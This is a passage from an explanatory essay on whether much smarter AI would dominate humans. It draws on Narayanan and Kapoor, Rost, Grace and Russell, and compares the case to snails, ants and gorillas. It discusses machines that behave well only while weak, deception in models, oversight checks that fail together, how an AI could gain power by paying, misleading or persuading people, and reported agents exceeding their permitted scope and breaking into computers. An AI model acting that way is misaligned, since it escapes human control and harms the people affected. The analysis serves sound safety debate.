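The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely heavily on this difference in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If a robot was told to get paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignored traffic laws or stole the clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything more important.

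This should catch machines that take instructions too literally. It is less likely to catch a machine that behaves well only while it is weak, like the one that left its off switch alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem. Testers can examine a machine's internals, use other AI systems to help, and add defences in case the tests miss something. Snails had no such advantages over humans, but testers can use them only if their methods keep up with the machines, which becomes harder as the gap grows.

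People also have institutions, such as courts and regulators, that let them control experts who know more than they do. Most citizens couldn't run a central bank, but legislators can question its governors, judge its record and change its powers. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that such checks assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern.

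Rost imagines a superintelligence with limited authority and applies six tests drawn from political theory and AI safety research. These include whether people can hold the authority to account and whether they can correct it or shut it down. Four of the tests show structural failures. Better institutions might address two of these by keeping the machine's mandate narrow and making the arrangement more resilient. Rost thinks the other two need new political theory. One is that citizens couldn't follow the machine's reasons. The other is domination. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines this as a capacity to interfere arbitrarily with others, even if it is never used, so a perfectly kind machine could still dominate us.

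Rost also warns that separate checks could start to fail together, because they all depend on people being able to oversee the machine. Suppose auditors, courts and legislators each miss one abuse in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one abuse in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three rely on the same explanation from the machine, and nobody can tell it is false, they will miss the same abuses.

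Some safeguards don't require anyone to understand the machine. Narayanan and Kapoor mention giving a system only the access it needs for its task, and circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit. A time lock on a bank vault is similar, because it keeps out even clever thieves unless they find another way in. A machine as far ahead of us as we are of snails might well find a way around such safeguards, but a slightly superhuman one might not.

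### Would machines trade with us?

Humans can also talk, so they could try to make a deal with the machines. People worried about AI sometimes reply that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, who works at AI Impacts, thinks they misunderstand why we don't.

Grace (2023) points out that ants could do a lot of useful work for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, digging tunnels for cables or chasing other insects off crops. She estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, so $5 might be a fair wage. She guesses, based on how fast meat ants strip a carcass, that the colony could move about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour.

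We can't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return. They may also lack the memory to keep a promise. Even a very simple message would help both sides, since we could offer a colony honey to leave the house instead of killing the ants. Machines can already talk to us, so this obstacle wouldn't apply to them. Even if most of their ideas were beyond us, it wouldn't matter much, because we could still understand an offer like "go over there and we won't kill you."

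Grace's argument shows that a large gap in power doesn't by itself make the weaker side useless, but not that humans would stay useful. She accepts that machines will probably be able to do everything we do at some point, whereas ants can still do things we can't.

Economists would add that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 1,000 programs or check 1,000, while a person can write one or check ten. The machine writes one fewer program for each one it checks. If it gives the person five programs in exchange for checking ten, the person ends the hour with five programs instead of one, and the machine gives up five programs instead of ten.

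But a person also needs food, land and energy. If the resources that support one person could run another machine, whoever controls those resources would get far more work from the machine than from the person. Trade would then protect people only if they kept control of the resources they live on. That depends on whether machines respect property or people can defend it. A more powerful machine would have less reason to trade for something it could take. Grace notes that we can't take by force most of what ants could offer, but we could certainly take their land.

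### Gorillas

Russell often compares our situation to that of gorillas. Campanella (2024) describes how the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the human lineage, around ten million years ago. Humans and gorillas share almost 98% of their genes. Yet humans dominate the world, while both species of gorilla are critically endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests.

Gorillas are much stronger than we are. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* gives three reasons why we aren't at the mercy of gorillas, elephants or tigers: we have tools such as spears and tranquiliser guns, we work together in large numbers, and we can outwit them, which they can't do to us.

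The gorilla is a better analogy than the snail in one respect. Gorillas are far more intelligent than snails, so if they are already at our mercy, machines could have us at theirs with a much smaller lead than Hawking described. Russell makes the same point about chimpanzees in reply to Kelly's objection to a single scale of intelligence. He writes that whether or not we can rank humans and chimpanzees, chimpanzees "survive only because we deign to allow it".

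The gorilla comparison is also slightly more hopeful than the dam. Mountain gorilla numbers have grown since the 1980s because people decided to protect them. So being at the mercy of a more intelligent species doesn't have to end in extinction, though the gorillas had no say in the decision.

But for most of the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed, gorillas had little to fear from us. Human brains have changed little in that time, so our power over gorillas must have grown mainly through culture. A gorilla couldn't have absorbed that culture, which suggests that intelligence was necessary for human power but took a very long time to produce it.

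### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think power is what matters, and they define it as the ability to change one's environment. By that measure, they say, modern humans are "superintelligent" compared with our ancestors because of our knowledge and technology. They see AI as one more technology that adds to our power, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use it.

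Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep growing, so their argument doesn't depend on a limit to those capabilities. They disagree with people like Russell about how we can prevent capable machines from causing a catastrophe. Those who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that very capable machines will become powerful, and so try to give them the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will work reliably and would rather keep capable machines from gaining that much power.

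Their definition leaves out the conflict that Russell's is about. If AI adds to human power only when it does what people want, then people facing an AI that works against them are "people with AI" only if they have another AI they can trust. Even then, a person may add little to the team, as in chess. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a human chess player can hardly do better than defer to the program, but they think few real-world tasks are like chess. They predicted, for instance, that AI wouldn't be much better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests. AI has since been more persuasive than human experts, though in those experiments nobody could give away more than £1.

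They also expect companies to keep AI under control because poorly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be profitable. Self-driving cars support this. Waymo, which reportedly has the most careful safety culture of the four companies they compare, has been more successful than Cruise, which lost its license, or Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. They give social media as a counterexample. It is hard to trace a harm from social media to one company's product, so neither customers nor regulators did much to punish carelessness. They leave out military AI, where the pressure to give machines more power may be strongest.

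A different objection is that thinking alone doesn't get much done. One of the "heresies" Kelly (2017) lists is that intelligence is only one factor in progress. In an older post on The Technium, he used "thinkism" to mean the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone. His examples were curing cancer and prolonging life, which also require experiments on living things.

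Even a very fast thinker would have to wait for experiments, but a machine could get other people to do the work. Hawking was almost completely paralysed for decades, yet he wrote bestselling books and advanced physics with the help of assistants, colleagues and a speech computer. People helped him because they valued him and his work, but a machine could pay people, mislead them or persuade them that its goals were good. With an internet connection, it could earn money through remote work and use that money to hire a laboratory.

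Gaining power may also require less new knowledge than curing cancer. Generals have taken over countries with weapons they already had, and fraud doesn't require scientific discoveries. Still, a machine that tried any of this would meet opponents. Banks watch for fraud, and companies defend their computers, increasingly with their own AI. The machine's success would depend on how far ahead of those defences it was.

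### How large the gap has to be

Russell is right that the argument for catastrophe doesn't require a machine as far above us as we are above snails. He writes that all it takes "to assure catastrophe" is a highly competent machine and people who can't fully specify what they want. This claim is too strong, because it assumes that the machine has enough access to do serious damage and that nobody corrects it in time.

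In their May 2014 article, Hawking, Russell and their co-authors imagined machines outsmarting financial markets, inventing more than human researchers, manipulating leaders and developing "weapons we cannot even understand". Only the last suggests an enormous gap, and even that isn't clear, because most people already don't understand how some human-made weapons, such as nerve agents, work.

At some of these skills, a small advantage is enough. Suppose a trader has a 52% chance of winning each even-money bet. Over 10,000 independent bets, the chance of winning fewer than half is only about 1 in 30,000. In real markets, large bets move prices and rivals copy successful methods, so the profits would shrink. But a machine could still make a lot of money with a lead over human traders far smaller than our lead over snails.

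Even machines no more intelligent than people could be hard to stop if many copies shared a goal and coordinated well. A million copies of a system only as good as a skilled professional, each working 168 hours a week instead of 40, would do as much work as 4.2 million professionals. But they would need many computers, which people could switch off, and any weakness in one copy would probably be in all of them.

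| | What the machines could do | What might still stop them |
|---|---|---|
| A snail-sized gap | Get around almost any safeguard people could devise | Little except their own goals |
| A modest lead in key skills | Beat the best people at trading, persuasion or hacking | Limits on access, other AI systems, early detection |
| Very many copies at human level | As much work as millions of people | Control of the computers, flaws that all the copies share |

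Every dictator so far has had only human intelligence, so a catastrophe doesn't require more than that. Machines also don't have to surpass us in general before they break rules. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had exceeded their permitted scope during tests and broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they make it harder to argue that people can wait for a much larger gap before worrying about control.

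The possible benefits don't depend on a gap as wide as the one between humans and snails either. Russell estimates that giving everyone on Earth a living standard considered respectable in rich countries would raise the world's annual output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion. He thinks machines as versatile as people could achieve this with existing technology. Hawking told another reader that everyone could then live in luxury if the machines' owners shared the wealth, but most people could end up "miserably poor" if they didn't.

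A larger gap would still make the danger worse, because mistakes would be harder to correct. People might have time to notice and fix a problem with machines that were only slightly ahead of them. But they would probably have to get the machines' goals right before the gap grew as large as Hawking imagined, because they couldn't count on being able to fix them afterward.

Beyond some point, though, a larger gap would make little difference to our ability to resist. A mouse is much more intelligent than a snail, but neither can stop a bulldozer. The outcome would then depend on whether the machines cared about us at all. Indifferent machines might not spare us even if it were easy, just as dam builders rarely move anthills before flooding a valley, though doing so would take little effort. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so machines that could use the rest would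 lose almost nothing by leaving us our share, but they might still take it if they didn't care about us.
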